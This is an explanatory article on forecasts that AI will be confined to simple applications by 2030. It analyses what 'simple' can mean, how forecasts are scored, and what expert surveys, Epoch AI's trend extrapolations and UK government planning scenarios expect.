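# Forecasts that AI will be confined to simple applications by 2030, and how such predictions have fared

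## What would it mean for AI to be confined to simple applications in 2030?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that normally requires human intelligence, like writing a letter or reading a medical scan. Some economists, researchers and forecasters expect that in 2030 it will still be mostly an assistant for simple work, such as drafting e-mails, summarising documents and answering customers' routine questions. Others expect systems that carry out whole projects with little help.

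Even with 2030 near, it is hard to tell who is right, because the claim that AI will stay confined to simple applications is vague. "Simple" has at least four meanings, and a system can be simple in one sense but not in another. "Confined" might mean that AI can't do more, or only that people don't use it for more. People who make the claim often don't say how to judge in 2030 whether it came true.

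### The systems in question

Most of the argument concerns large language models, which are programs that learn from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Given "the capital of France is", for example, such a model puts a high probability on "Paris". Developers then train it further, rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones, until it follows instructions and works through problems. ChatGPT is the best-known product of this kind. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence to which over 100 experts contributed, classes such systems as general-purpose AI because one system can do many kinds of task. It contrasts them with narrow AI, which does one thing, such as playing chess. Narrow AI isn't necessarily simple, since chess programs can beat every human player.

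An agent is a language model that developers have connected to tools (a web browser, a memory, a set of files) and allowed to pursue a goal over many steps. A chatbot asked to plan a weekend in Lisbon writes an itinerary, while an agent can search for the flights, compare them, fill in the forms and pay. Under the definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agent also adapts when the outcome of a step is uncertain and works "with little to no human oversight".

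Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A model may have seen the tasks in its training text, in which case a high score partly reflects memory. Even when it hasn't, the score measures only what the scoring rule covers. For example, Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which an agent wrote code that worked, but people still had to put significant effort into its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it.

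### Four meanings of "simple"

The most literal meaning of "simple" is *short*. One might predict that AI in 2030 will manage five-minute jobs, such as replying to a landlord about a dripping tap, and fail at five-day ones. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced a measure of this, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software and research, and then looked for the length of task that an AI model completes 50% of the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, so a model with a two-hour time horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of current measurements from the research organisation METR, gives horizons for 80% success as well as 50%.

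A forecast that AI will only do short tasks means little unless it specifies which tasks and how often the AI must succeed. Bengio and colleagues cite 2025 figures in which the best systems succeeded half the time on software tasks of just over two hours, but 80% of the time only on tasks of about 25 minutes. The kind of task matters even more. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that involves looking at a screen and operating a computer than for software tasks, and put the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

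A task can also be simple because it is *routine*, meaning that someone could write down every step in advance. Copying figures from a stack of invoices into a ledger is routine, even if it takes weeks. Ordinary software has done such work for decades. An article from the technical publisher O'Reilly quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying, "Software 1.0 easily automates what you can specify." Writing a wedding speech takes an evening at most, but it isn't routine, because nobody can write down the rules for a good one. A language model that produces even a passable speech is therefore already doing non-routine work, which makes "AI will be limited to routine tasks" a much bolder prediction than it sounds.

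Other tasks have results that are *easy to check*. A seating plan for that same wedding, with a hundred guests and a dozen relatives who must not share a table, may take hours to work out but only a minute to check. Karpathy thinks this property is now the best predictor of what AI will learn to do, because of how developers train models. In a passage that Willison (2025) reproduces, Karpathy compares this training to practice. The system makes an attempt, an automatic check scores it, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to a good score. This cycle repeats many times, so the task must allow fresh starts, it must be practical to make many attempts, and something must be able to score each one. Where no such check exists, the model has to rely on imitating people or on skills carried over from other tasks.

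Tasks that are easy to check can still be hard to do. In the same essay, as MarketNews reposted it, Karpathy gives mathematics and programming as examples of checkable work, and thinks AI might pass the best human experts there while lagging in creative and strategic work. If he is right, AI could be limited to checkable tasks in 2030 and still do some of the hardest intellectual work. It is unclear how much work is checkable, and the O'Reilly article warns that verification might turn out harder than training the models. The economist Daron Acemoglu's distinction between easy and hard tasks for AI also depends partly on whether a task has a clear measure of success.

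In the last meaning, AI only assists, and a person stays responsible for the work. For example, a family doctor has an AI system draft a referral letter, then reads it, corrects a dosage and signs. Engineers speak of a human in the loop, a term Bengio and colleagues use to mean that people keep the authority to decide by reviewing and approving actions before the system carries them out. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes something similar in the least advanced of its three scenarios for 2030, where AI is "a capable assisting technology for humans".

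Restricting AI to an assisting role doesn't limit how difficult its work can be. The law may require a doctor to sign a letter drafted by AI, however good the letter is, so the limit on the AI's role is legal rather than technical. A busy doctor may also sign without reading, which leaves the doctor formally responsible for a decision the AI has in effect made. Bengio and colleagues note the danger that people trust wrong answers because the system presents them fluently and confidently.

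The four criteria can give conflicting answers about the same system. For example, a software company might ask an agent to fix a fault that would take a good programmer two days to find. Nobody knows the cause, so nobody can write out the steps. Automatic tests will show whether the repair works, and an engineer approves it before customers get it. The task is neither short nor routine, but it is easy to check to the extent that the tests cover it, and the agent only assists. A sceptic and an enthusiast could therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether this is a simple application.

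A chatbot that grants or refuses refunds of under £20 is simple in some senses but not others. Each decision is short and follows written rules, but no person checks it before the money moves. Similarly, in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt expects AI to stay on task much longer without supervision, "especially for well-specified, simple tasks". Such work is simple in that it is well specified, but it is also long and unsupervised.

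### What AI can do, how far people use it, and what changes as a result

Even if everyone agreed on what "simple" means, the forecast would still contain three separate claims, about what an AI system can do when given a task (capability), how far people and firms use it in practice (adoption), and whether it measurably changes productivity, wages or employment (effect).

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 report for the research institute RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues trace much of the confusion in AI forecasting to people conflating AI's capabilities with its effects. Computer scientists usually forecast capabilities, while economists usually forecast effects. They use "artificial general intelligence" to mean, roughly, AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. In their example, a researcher who predicts such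 AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major impact on labour until 2045 may both be correct.

American factories began installing working electric motors two to four decades before productivity rose across manufacturing. Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI will take that long, since a software company can deliver its product to the whole world at once, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. That figure measures adoption, though, and is not direct evidence of an effect on productivity.

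In medicine, AI's capability has run ahead of its use, while in programming AI is already widely used but its effect is uncertain. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI systems have diagnosed patients more accurately than doctors in some simulated settings, but lacked the reliability and consistency that real clinics need. Some studies found that programmers with an AI assistant finished certain tasks 20 to 30% faster. Another found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on complex tasks, while believing that the AI had sped them up. Coding assistants therefore look successful when judged by their number of users, but not when judged by how long that last group took.

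Each of the three is harder to define than it looks. A system might be said to have a capability, for example, if it succeeds once in a laboratory at a cost of thousands of pounds. Karger and colleagues set a much higher bar by telling survey respondents to count something as achieved only if an AI system could do it as cheaply and reliably as humans do today. They also explained that their scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely people used it, and asked respondents to bear in mind that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could delay its use.

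Adoption is also hard to measure. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) observes that estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely, partly because researchers define adoption differently. It gives the example of the accounting firm KPMG, which bought an AI assistant from an outside provider that also offers it to KPMG's competitors. The paper finds it hard to say whether this is a firm adopting a tool or changing how it works, and two surveys could reasonably count it differently.

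### What makes a forecast checkable

The forecast that "AI will remain a tool for simple tasks for the foreseeable future" can never be proven false, because it has no end date and people can call any impressive task simple once a machine has done it. A checkable forecast needs a date, a probability and a rule for deciding the outcome, which forecasters call the resolution rule.

An invented example of a checkable forecast is "There is a 40% chance that, by 31 December 2030, an AI system on general sale will prepare a small company's annual accounts from its raw bank records without human help, and that independent accountants will pass at least nine sets out of ten." This can be scored on 1 January 2031, even by someone who thinks the test is a poor one. The phrase "on general sale" makes it a forecast of capability. If it said instead that a quarter of small companies will use such a system,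 it would be a forecast of adoption, and the same person might put the chance at 10%.

A rule precise enough for a judge to apply is nearly always narrower than the idea behind it, and Sarma and colleagues point out that narrow targets are easier to meet. They think this probably makes the dates in prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, too early as estimates of anything broader. For example, an AI that passes the accounts test might still be very bad at running an accounts department.

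The probability is what allows scoring. The usual method is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. Write the forecast as a number *p* between 0 and 1, and the outcome *o* as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score for one question is (*p* − *o*)², and a forecaster's overall score is the average across questions. Lower is better. Suppose the event happens:

- A forecaster who gave it 10% scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81.
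- One who gave it 50% scores (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25.
- One who gave it 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01.

If it doesn't happen, the scores for 10% and 90% are swapped. Squaring the gap penalizes confident mistakes far more than timid ones, and it means forecasters can expect their best score by giving the probability they actually believe. Suppose one of ten questions comes true. Someone who said 10% every time scores 0.81 once and 0.01 nine times, for an average of 0.09. Someone who said 0% every time was exactly right on nine questions but does slightly worse, at 0.10. Saying 50% every time gives 0.25. If five of the ten come true, the 10% forecaster's average rises to 0.41, much worse than the 50% forecaster's 0.25. Scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare because some sets are easier.

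Forecasters are well calibrated if the things to which they give a 10% chance happen about one time in ten, the things to which they give 70% happen about seven times in ten, and so on. Someone who makes twenty independent 10% forecasts, each with exactly the right probability, has an 88% chance of seeing at least one of those events happen. So when AI does something that an expert thought unlikely, that single surprise is poor evidence that the expert forecasts badly. Five or more surprises out of twenty would be stronger evidence, because a well-calibrated forecaster would see that many only about 4% of the time.

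That last figure assumes that the twenty questions are independent, but with AI they rarely are. One improvement in training can carry a model past benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science in the same month, and a forecaster who underrated that improvement will be wrong about all three.

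## What do experts and the public expect AI to be able to do by 2030?

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030 and asked people how likely each one was. They surveyed 69 economists, 27 people working in the AI industry, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions. Most of them qualified by finishing in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run by a research agency of the American intelligence services.

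In outline, the three descriptions were:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can write a literature review as well as a good PhD student and do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day. It can top up an online grocery order, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- In the moderate scenario, AI is more like a colleague, able to do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days and to run laboratories that make rapid advances in solar cells. Robots wash dishes as fast as people do, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
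- In the rapid scenario, AI is better than people at most mental and physical tasks and can compress years of research into months or even days. It outperforms every freelance programmer, paralegal and customer service agent, and it can write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.

In an earlier survey with the same scenarios, AI counted as matching people on cost and reliability only if the computing cost no more than a suitable professional's salary for the same length of time, and the results were typically as reliable as those of people who did the task for a living in 2025. Many impressive demonstrations wouldn't meet this standard. An AI system that translated contracts well but invented a clause in one out of every fifty wouldn't count, because professional translators are more reliable than that.

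Economists on average gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%, for a combined 61.4% on the moderate and rapid scenarios. The public's average was similar for the slow scenario (40.8%) but higher for the rapid one (18.1%). Superforecasters were the most cautious, giving the slow scenario 45.0%, slightly more than the moderate one, and the rapid scenario 12.6%. Karger and colleagues group the people from industry and policy as "AI experts", whose median answers were 30% for slow, 50% for moderate and 15% for rapid.

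Forecasts varied far more within each group than between groups. For example, a quarter of the AI experts gave the slow scenario a probability of 16.5% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. Whether someone is an economist or works for an AI company is therefore a poor guide to what they expect from AI in 2030.

The people who responded may also be unusually interested in AI. The survey took eight hours on average, and although Karger and colleagues paid experts $100 an hour, only about 3% of the 4,866 they invited completed it. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited. Weighting the answers to correct for experience and region made little difference, but it could not correct for interest in AI, and people more interested in AI might well expect more from it. Only two of the economists were on the survey's list of very well-known names, such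 as Nobel prizewinners.

The slow scenario is the closest the survey comes to AI confined to simple applications, but it still includes day-long programming jobs, which usually aren't routine. AI in this scenario is simple mainly in the sense that it assists people. Because the slow scenario was the least advanced option, someone who expects AI in 2030 to do little more than draft e-mails and answer routine questions would still have had to favour it. The economists' average probability for that narrower forecast therefore can't be above 39%, and is presumably well below it.

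Respondents who expected very capable AI didn't necessarily expect a very different economy. The median economist forecast growth of 2.5% a year for 2025–2029, compared with a recent rate of 2.4%, and only 3.3% if the rapid scenario came true. Economists cited slow adoption, ageing populations, possible infrastructure shortages and the long time earlier technologies took to affect growth. Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree about the long-run economy mostly because they differ on what capable AI would do to it, rather than on how capable AI will become.

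### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Some of the same researchers work on a longer study, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), at the Forecasting Research Institute. Every month for three years, the institute sends questions about AI to a panel of computer scientists, economists, AI industry professionals and policy researchers. It also surveys superforecasters and members of the public. Because many of the same people answer each time, the institute can see who changes their mind.

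In the panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025), the median expert forecast that in 2030 AI would assist with 18% of US work hours and use 7% of US electricity, and that 15% of adults would use it for companionship.

All three forecasts are about adoption, and they fit almost any view of what AI will be able to do. Spread evenly across all workers, 18% of work hours is just under an hour and a half of each eight-hour day. People could reach that figure with a chatbot that only tidies up their e-mails, or with AI that does extremely difficult work in a few industries and hardly any in the rest.

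According to the report, the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of warnings from the heads of AI companies that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, is imminent. The experts weren't very sure of their forecasts. About half of the total variation came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### The dispute over the scenario question

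LEAP's first round also included the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. The institute announced in November 2025 that the average expert gave the slow scenario a 28% chance and the rapid one a 23% chance. Within days, a critic attacked the question in an Effective Altruism Forum post titled *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025).

The critic exaggerated in calling even the slow scenario artificial general intelligence (AGI) or nearly so. In that scenario, AI matches a competent human assistant only on well-defined tasks of an hour or less, its novels need heavy rewriting, and it rarely solves hard problems in a new way. But the critic was right that the scale lacked a low enough option. Respondents who expected AI to stay roughly where it was in 2025 had to choose the slow scenario, as did those who expected everything in it to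 come true.

This might have pushed the answers upwards, because the options people are shown influence their judgments, an effect known as anchoring. A respondent who sees AI doing half of all day-long programming jobs under the heading "slow progress" may feel that it would be odd to expect less.

One of the LEAP report's authors replied in the comments that the question asked which scenario would *best match* reality, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that the panelists could understand this. The author said a longer list of scenarios would also have taken respondents more time and made their answers worse. Some people, the author added, had the opposite objection, because they thought AI had already achieved the slow scenario.

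Another commenter found that last view astonishing. If informed people can't agree on whether a scenario has already happened, some of their apparent disagreement about 2030 is about the present. The commenter suggested defining slow progress as no significant improvement on 2025, and asking separately what AI could already do. This would have been a better question, and it would have given people who expect AI to stay limited an answer they could agree with.

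It is unclear how much the missing option mattered, and finding out would require giving different versions of the question to similar groups. The critic cited an earlier survey by the institute, in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of other unlikely events. The LEAP author replied that this reflects a special difficulty with measuring very small probabilities. That seems right, so a change of wording would probably affect the scenario answers much less. Still, Karger and colleagues used the same three options, so the economists' 61.4% is open to the same doubt.

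A more basic problem is that the 28% and 23% weren't probabilities. The institute had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. The average expert predicted that 28% would choose slow and 23% rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate.

Elections show the difference between a share and a probability. Suppose a pollster expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote in a two-way race. If the pollster's forecasts have a typical error (a standard deviation) of three percentage points, the candidate has about a 95% chance of winning. If the typical error is ten points, the chance is only about 69%, even though the predicted share is still 55%.

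Two LEAP experts could both answer "28%" for the slow scenario while expecting different votes. One is certain that the panelists will split 28–49–23, because people will always read the scenarios differently, so she sees no chance that slow will come top. The other is certain that the panelists will be unanimous, and thinks there is a 28% chance that they will all choose slow. His answer is an average over a vote of 100% and a vote of zero, so it equals the probability he gives to slow coming top. Nobody could tell from the answers alone which expert had given which.

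The institute asked the question indirectly because no referee can observe whether progress was "slow", but the institute can count the panelists' votes in 2030 and reward those who predicted them well. The LEAP author continued to defend presenting the results as probabilities. But after the critic and another forum user, titotal, pressed the point, the institute changed the report in December 2025 to describe the 23% as the share of panelists whom the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. It made the same correction to *Introducing LEAP*, its original announcement.

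The 28% therefore doesn't show how likely the experts thought slow progress was. The economists' 38.6% is a better guide, because Karger and colleagues asked for the probability of each scenario. But a scenario counts as having come true if a panel of experts would judge it the best match for what happened.

### What people expected in 2026

In February 2026 the institute gave the LEAP panel a shortened version of the economists' survey, so Karger and colleagues could compare two groups on the same scenarios. The table gives the median probabilities. Each median is calculated separately, so the rows don't add up to exactly 100%.

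| Group | Karger and colleagues: slow / moderate / rapid | LEAP, February 2026: slow / moderate / rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 40% / 50% / 10% | 25% / 50% / 20% |
| AI experts | 30% / 50% / 15% | 20% / 55% / 23% |
| Superforecasters | 41% / 46% / 10% | 26% / 54% / 15% |
| General public | 30% / 45% / 19% | 28% / 49% / 20% |

Economists, AI experts and superforecasters all gave the slow scenario much less weight in LEAP than in the other survey, while the public's answers barely differed. Timing may explain part of this. The LEAP respondents all answered in February or at the start of March, but some people in the other survey answered as early as October, before the winter's new models came out. The two surveys also recruited different experts, and we can't tell from the medians how much of the gap that explains.

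A later round gives firmer evidence that people changed their minds, because it compares the same people's answers at two dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers answers from April and May, asked panelists to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Among people who had also answered in the summer of 2025, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. The changes were small, and about three quarters of the participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer. The superforecasters' average rose the most, though they had been more sceptical than the experts.

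In the same round, the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 some AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. The superforecasters' median date was 2028 and the public's was 2037. The longest tasks AI could do at an 80% success rate took a skilled person an hour and a half when the survey opened and just over three hours by the time it closed.

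If the experts are right, there is about an even chance that AI in 2030 will reliably do a day's work in software. "Only short tasks" would then be a poor description of what it can do in software, though it might still fit other kinds of work. METR found that the time horizon for operating a computer by sight was 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. If that gap persisted, an eight-hour horizon in software would correspond to only about five to twelve minutes for operating a computer by sight. The gap may well shrink, but we can't infer that from forecasts about software tasks.

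Few of the experts expected AGI by 2030, at least on the institute's demanding definition. The definition requires an AI system on general sale to outperform 90% of human professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that they would, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives a rough overall chance of 20% by 2039, and the chance by 2030 must be lower. The typical expert therefore expects AI in 2030 to do a good deal more than simple tasks, but not to be able to replace the best people in most professions.

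### Anthropic's staff and everyone else

The American public and the staff of one AI company differ in their expectations much more than any of the groups above do. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared a survey of American adults with a poll of staff at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude and published the study. 5% of American workers expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030, while over half of Anthropic's staff did. On average, American workers expected AI to be able to do 28% of their work, and Anthropic's staff expected 75% (NDTV, *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, 2026).

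Some of this gap reflects differences in people's jobs rather than in their opinions about AI. A roofer and a programmer who agree on what AI will be able to do in 2030 should still give very different answers about their own work. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, notes that manual and service jobs are more common among American workers than at Anthropic, and that people in skilled trades, production and transport expected AI to take on the least.

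Comparing similar jobs narrows the gap only slightly, however. American workers in computing, engineering and science expected AI to be able to do 33% of their work, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030* (2026). Regular AI users among them expected 40%, still little more than half the figure for Anthropic's staff.

The two groups largely agreed about what AI could do in 2026. About a quarter of each thought it could already design, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a skilled professional. But the staff expected faster progress. Nine in ten of them thought AI would be able to do this by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. By 2030, 91% of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-worthy discovery, compared with 39% of the public.

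The survey listed eight tasks, from routine e-mails to the Nobel-level discovery. For some of them, between 19% and 40% of American adults said AI would never match a skilled professional. No more than 2% of respondents at Anthropic said so of any task.

TecnoAndroid argues that the staff's early access to unreleased models can't explain the gap, since that access should also have affected their view of present-day AI. This argument is only partly convincing. Someone who has watched several models improve before their release could agree with everyone else about what AI can do now and still know more about how fast it is getting better.

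People who use AI more expect more from it. Among Americans who regularly used it at work, 56% thought it would be able to do at least seven of the eight tasks by 2030, compared with 28% of those who had never used it. In a separate Anthropic survey of about 9,700 Claude users, over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within twelve months (The New Indian Express, *Over 35% of AI users expect the technology to handle most of their work within a year*). Using AI may raise people's expectations, but people who already expect a lot from it are also more likely to start using it, and these surveys can't separate these two effects.

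The figures for the public are less exact than they look. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, says the 10,980 American respondents came from an opt-in online panel. Half of them got questions about 2030, and the rest got questions about 2027. Depending on the question, 12% to 21% answered "don't know", and the researchers left these answers out of the percentages. If the share of "don't know" answers to the Nobel question was in that range, the 39% who said yes would be 31% to 34% of everyone who answered it. The 1,334 staff couldn't choose "don't know", although they could skip a question. When the pollsters repeated the public survey in September, the Nobel figure rose from 39% to 44%.

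The study's growth figures call for even more caution, because respondents may not have believed them. Sacher and colleagues entered each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, which gave a median growth rate for 2030 of 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff. When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public directly about growth in the years up to 2030, the median answer was 2.4%. People's own growth forecasts evidently differ from those the model derived from beliefs about AI, and this comparison can't show which are right.

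Anthropic also has a financial interest in the result. It sells AI, and it is moving towards a stock-market listing, as the Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* (2026) reports. Investors will pay more for its shares if they believe its future models will do most office work. The staff presumably gave their honest opinions, but many probably joined the company because they already expected a great deal from AI. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist and one of the study's authors, defends asking them on the grounds that the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI. That experience makes them well placed to judge how much of Anthropic's own work AI could take over by 2030, but it gives them no special knowledge of a nurse's or an electrician's work.

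## What do trend extrapolations, governments and companies say about 2030?

Surveys show what people expect, but not whether they have good reasons for it. *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report by Epoch AI, an institute that collects data on AI, extrapolates trends instead. The researchers measured how fast the main inputs to AI had been growing, asked whether anything would stop that growth before 2030, and worked out what AI would be able to do if it continued. Google DeepMind, a leading AI developer, commissioned the report, though the researchers state that the conclusions are their own. Google gains if people believe that AI will keep improving, but outsiders can check most of the trends against public figures.

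### How Epoch AI extends the trends

The most important input is compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Training compute for the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At fourfold a year, it would grow about a thousandfold in five years, which is roughly what Epoch AI projects for 2030. Its researchers compare this to the jump from OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4 (2023).

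Small differences in the annual growth rate compound over five years. Compute would grow 243-fold if it tripled every year and 3,125-fold if it quintupled. But the trend has been steady so far. According to Epoch AI, extending it in 2020 would have predicted the size of 2024's largest training run reasonably well.

The researchers then looked for anything that might break the trend, and found serious obstacles but no clear barrier:

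- The computers for training one of the largest models would cost about $200 billion by 2030. AI companies' revenue had been roughly tripling each year, and would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030 if it kept doing so.
- The largest training runs would need about 10 gigawatts of electricity, more than almost any single power plant produces. In 2025 they used a little over 100 megawatts. Developers could spread the work over several sites.
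- Developers may use up the public stock of human-written text before 2030. They could turn to images, video and text that AI models write themselves.

Epoch AI considers investment the largest uncertainty, since investors will keep paying only if they expect models to become more useful.

However, training compute only partly predicts a model's ability. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, differences in training compute account for 45% of the variation in models' scores. Epoch AI therefore extrapolates from the scores themselves, using benchmarks on which models have already begun to improve.

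This makes the forecast cautious, because AI may be able to do things by 2030 that it couldn't do at all in 2025. But the forecast may also be too optimistic, because a benchmark is usually easier than the job it represents. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, models fix bugs in real software, but almost all the fixes involve only one or two files, and automated tests check whether they work. A programmer also has to find out what the customer wants.

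In 2025 Epoch AI expected AI to solve SWE-bench Verified in 2026 and RE-Bench in 2027. RE-Bench is a set of research programming problems that take a person about eight hours. Epoch AI thought AI might solve FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems up to expert level, as early as 2027. It also expected AI to answer open-ended questions about laboratory procedures by 2030, but was much less sure of the date.

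AI reached the FrontierMath projection early, at least on the hardest problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of them in September 2026 (QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, 2026). The SWE-bench projection is harder to judge because some of the benchmark's tests are faulty. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions (The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*). The dates for RE-Bench and the laboratory questions are still to come.

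### The least that Epoch AI expects in science

Epoch AI considers it almost certain that by 2030 scientists will have AI assistants comparable to the coding assistants programmers had in 2025. Such assistants find information, make suggestions and finish small, well-defined jobs. Epoch AI thinks they will likely make scientists' desk work at least 10–20% more productive.

All of this is a minimum, compatible with AI staying confined to simple applications. The benchmark trends point to a good deal more. If they continue, AI will write complex scientific software from a plain description and help mathematicians turn a proof sketch into a form a computer can check. Software agents will also fix bugs and add features by themselves. Epoch AI is much less sure about open-ended problems, such as designing a new database from a rough list of requirements, because no benchmark covers them well.

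The 10–20% figure is poorly supported as a minimum. It comes from trials with programmers who started using an AI assistant in late 2023, and mathematicians and biologists may benefit less than programmers. Six of the seven studies of programmers that the researchers considered found gains. In the seventh, AI slowed experienced programmers down, and Epoch AI concedes that this study may be the most thorough. Models have improved a great deal since, so a gain of 10–20% by 2030 is plausible, but the minimum should allow for no gain at all.

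Laboratory work will probably change more slowly than desk work. A new drug typically takes eight years to get through trials and approval, so the drugs regulators approve in 2030 will mostly be ones that companies were already testing in 2025. AI could be excellent at finding promising molecules in 2030 even if few of them have become approved medicines.

### Why a planning scenario isn't a forecast

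The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes five possible futures that British officials can test their plans against. The office, which advises the government, developed the scenarios in 2023 with help from more than 70 experts. It published an update, *AI Scenarios 2030*, in June 2026.

Unlike a forecast, a planning scenario carries no probability, so it can't be given a Brier score. The office puts estimates of likelihood outside the scope of its update. A hospital can likewise rehearse for a power cut without estimating the risk, and the rehearsal isn't a mistake if no power cut happens.

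The Government Office for Science built its original scenarios from five uncertain factors, such as how capable AI becomes and how much people use it, and gave each factor a high and a low extreme. That made 32 combinations. The office discarded those that made no sense, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. Because they weren't voting for the likeliest five, the selection is little evidence of how likely each scenario is, and it would be wrong to give each a 20% chance.

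The scenarios aren't a complete list of possible futures either. In both sets, the office assumed that the British government would do nothing new about AI, so that officials could test policies against the scenarios. In the 2023 set, it also deliberately left out any largely favourable future. The real 2030 could combine parts of several scenarios, or start in one and move into another.

### From "AI Disappoints" to "Slow Burn"

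The least advanced scenario of 2023 was called "AI Disappoints". In its 2026 replacement, "Slow Burn", progress also slows and people use AI less than they might, but the AI is far more capable.

| In 2030 | AI Disappoints (2023 set) | Slow Burn (2026 set) |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | AI writes better text than in 2023 but still gets facts wrong, and struggles with tasks that have many steps | AI outperforms experts in software engineering and cybersecurity, but struggles with open-ended tasks and new ideas |
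| Supervision | AI usually needs close human oversight | People step in from time to time |
| Agents | A few organisations use partly independent agents | Many office workers manage several agents at once |
| Jobs | Most stay as they were | Junior and routine roles suffer, and much office work changes |
| Investment | Investors turn to fusion energy and quantum computing | Markets fall in 2028 and mostly recover by 2030 |

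AI Disappoints closely matches the forecast that AI will be confined to simple applications. In it, productivity barely rises, and businesses mostly use simple programs that they tend not to call AI.

The Government Office for Science dropped that scenario in its update, explaining that AI is "unlikely to conclusively disappoint", even if its most advanced capabilities take longer to arrive, because companies could find new uses for the models they already have.

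Parts of it had also become outdated. The Government Office for Science had imagined an "AI bust" in 2025, with investors pulling out after delays to several well-known systems. Instead, the largest technology firms more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025. A bust could still come, but it would now hit an industry with much better products. The office's update cites METR's estimate that, by February 2026, leading models succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person 12 hours. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI struggles with anything involving many steps.

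In Slow Burn, progress slows only after 2028, when developers run short of compute and of good data for specialised work, and reach the limits of current model designs. Even the lowest possible capability score in the update means AI substantially better than that of 2026. The office didn't include a scenario in which progress stops, and neither did the expert surveys.

Slow Burn differs from the slow scenario in the survey by Karger and colleagues, despite the similar name. In Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all code and completes software tasks that would take an experienced person days, which is closer to the survey's moderate scenario. But its robots only do repetitive work in places like factories, which is less than robots do even in the survey's slow scenario. We therefore can't infer much about the chance of Slow Burn from the probability economists gave the slow scenario.

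In the Slow Burn scenario, people limit the use of AI as much as the technology does. Firms worry about errors, legal liability and public hostility, so they adopt AI about as slowly as firms adopted electricity in the early twentieth century. The Government Office for Science calls this the lowest plausible level of adoption for 2030.

In a second scenario in the update, "Open Frontier", AI is as capable as in Slow Burn but spreads about as fast as the internet did in the early 2000s. Many companies compete, prices stay low, and anyone can download models nearly as good as the best. More people lose their jobs than in Slow Burn, and the economy grows more. Knowing what AI can do in 2030 would therefore not be enough to tell which of the two scenarios we were in.

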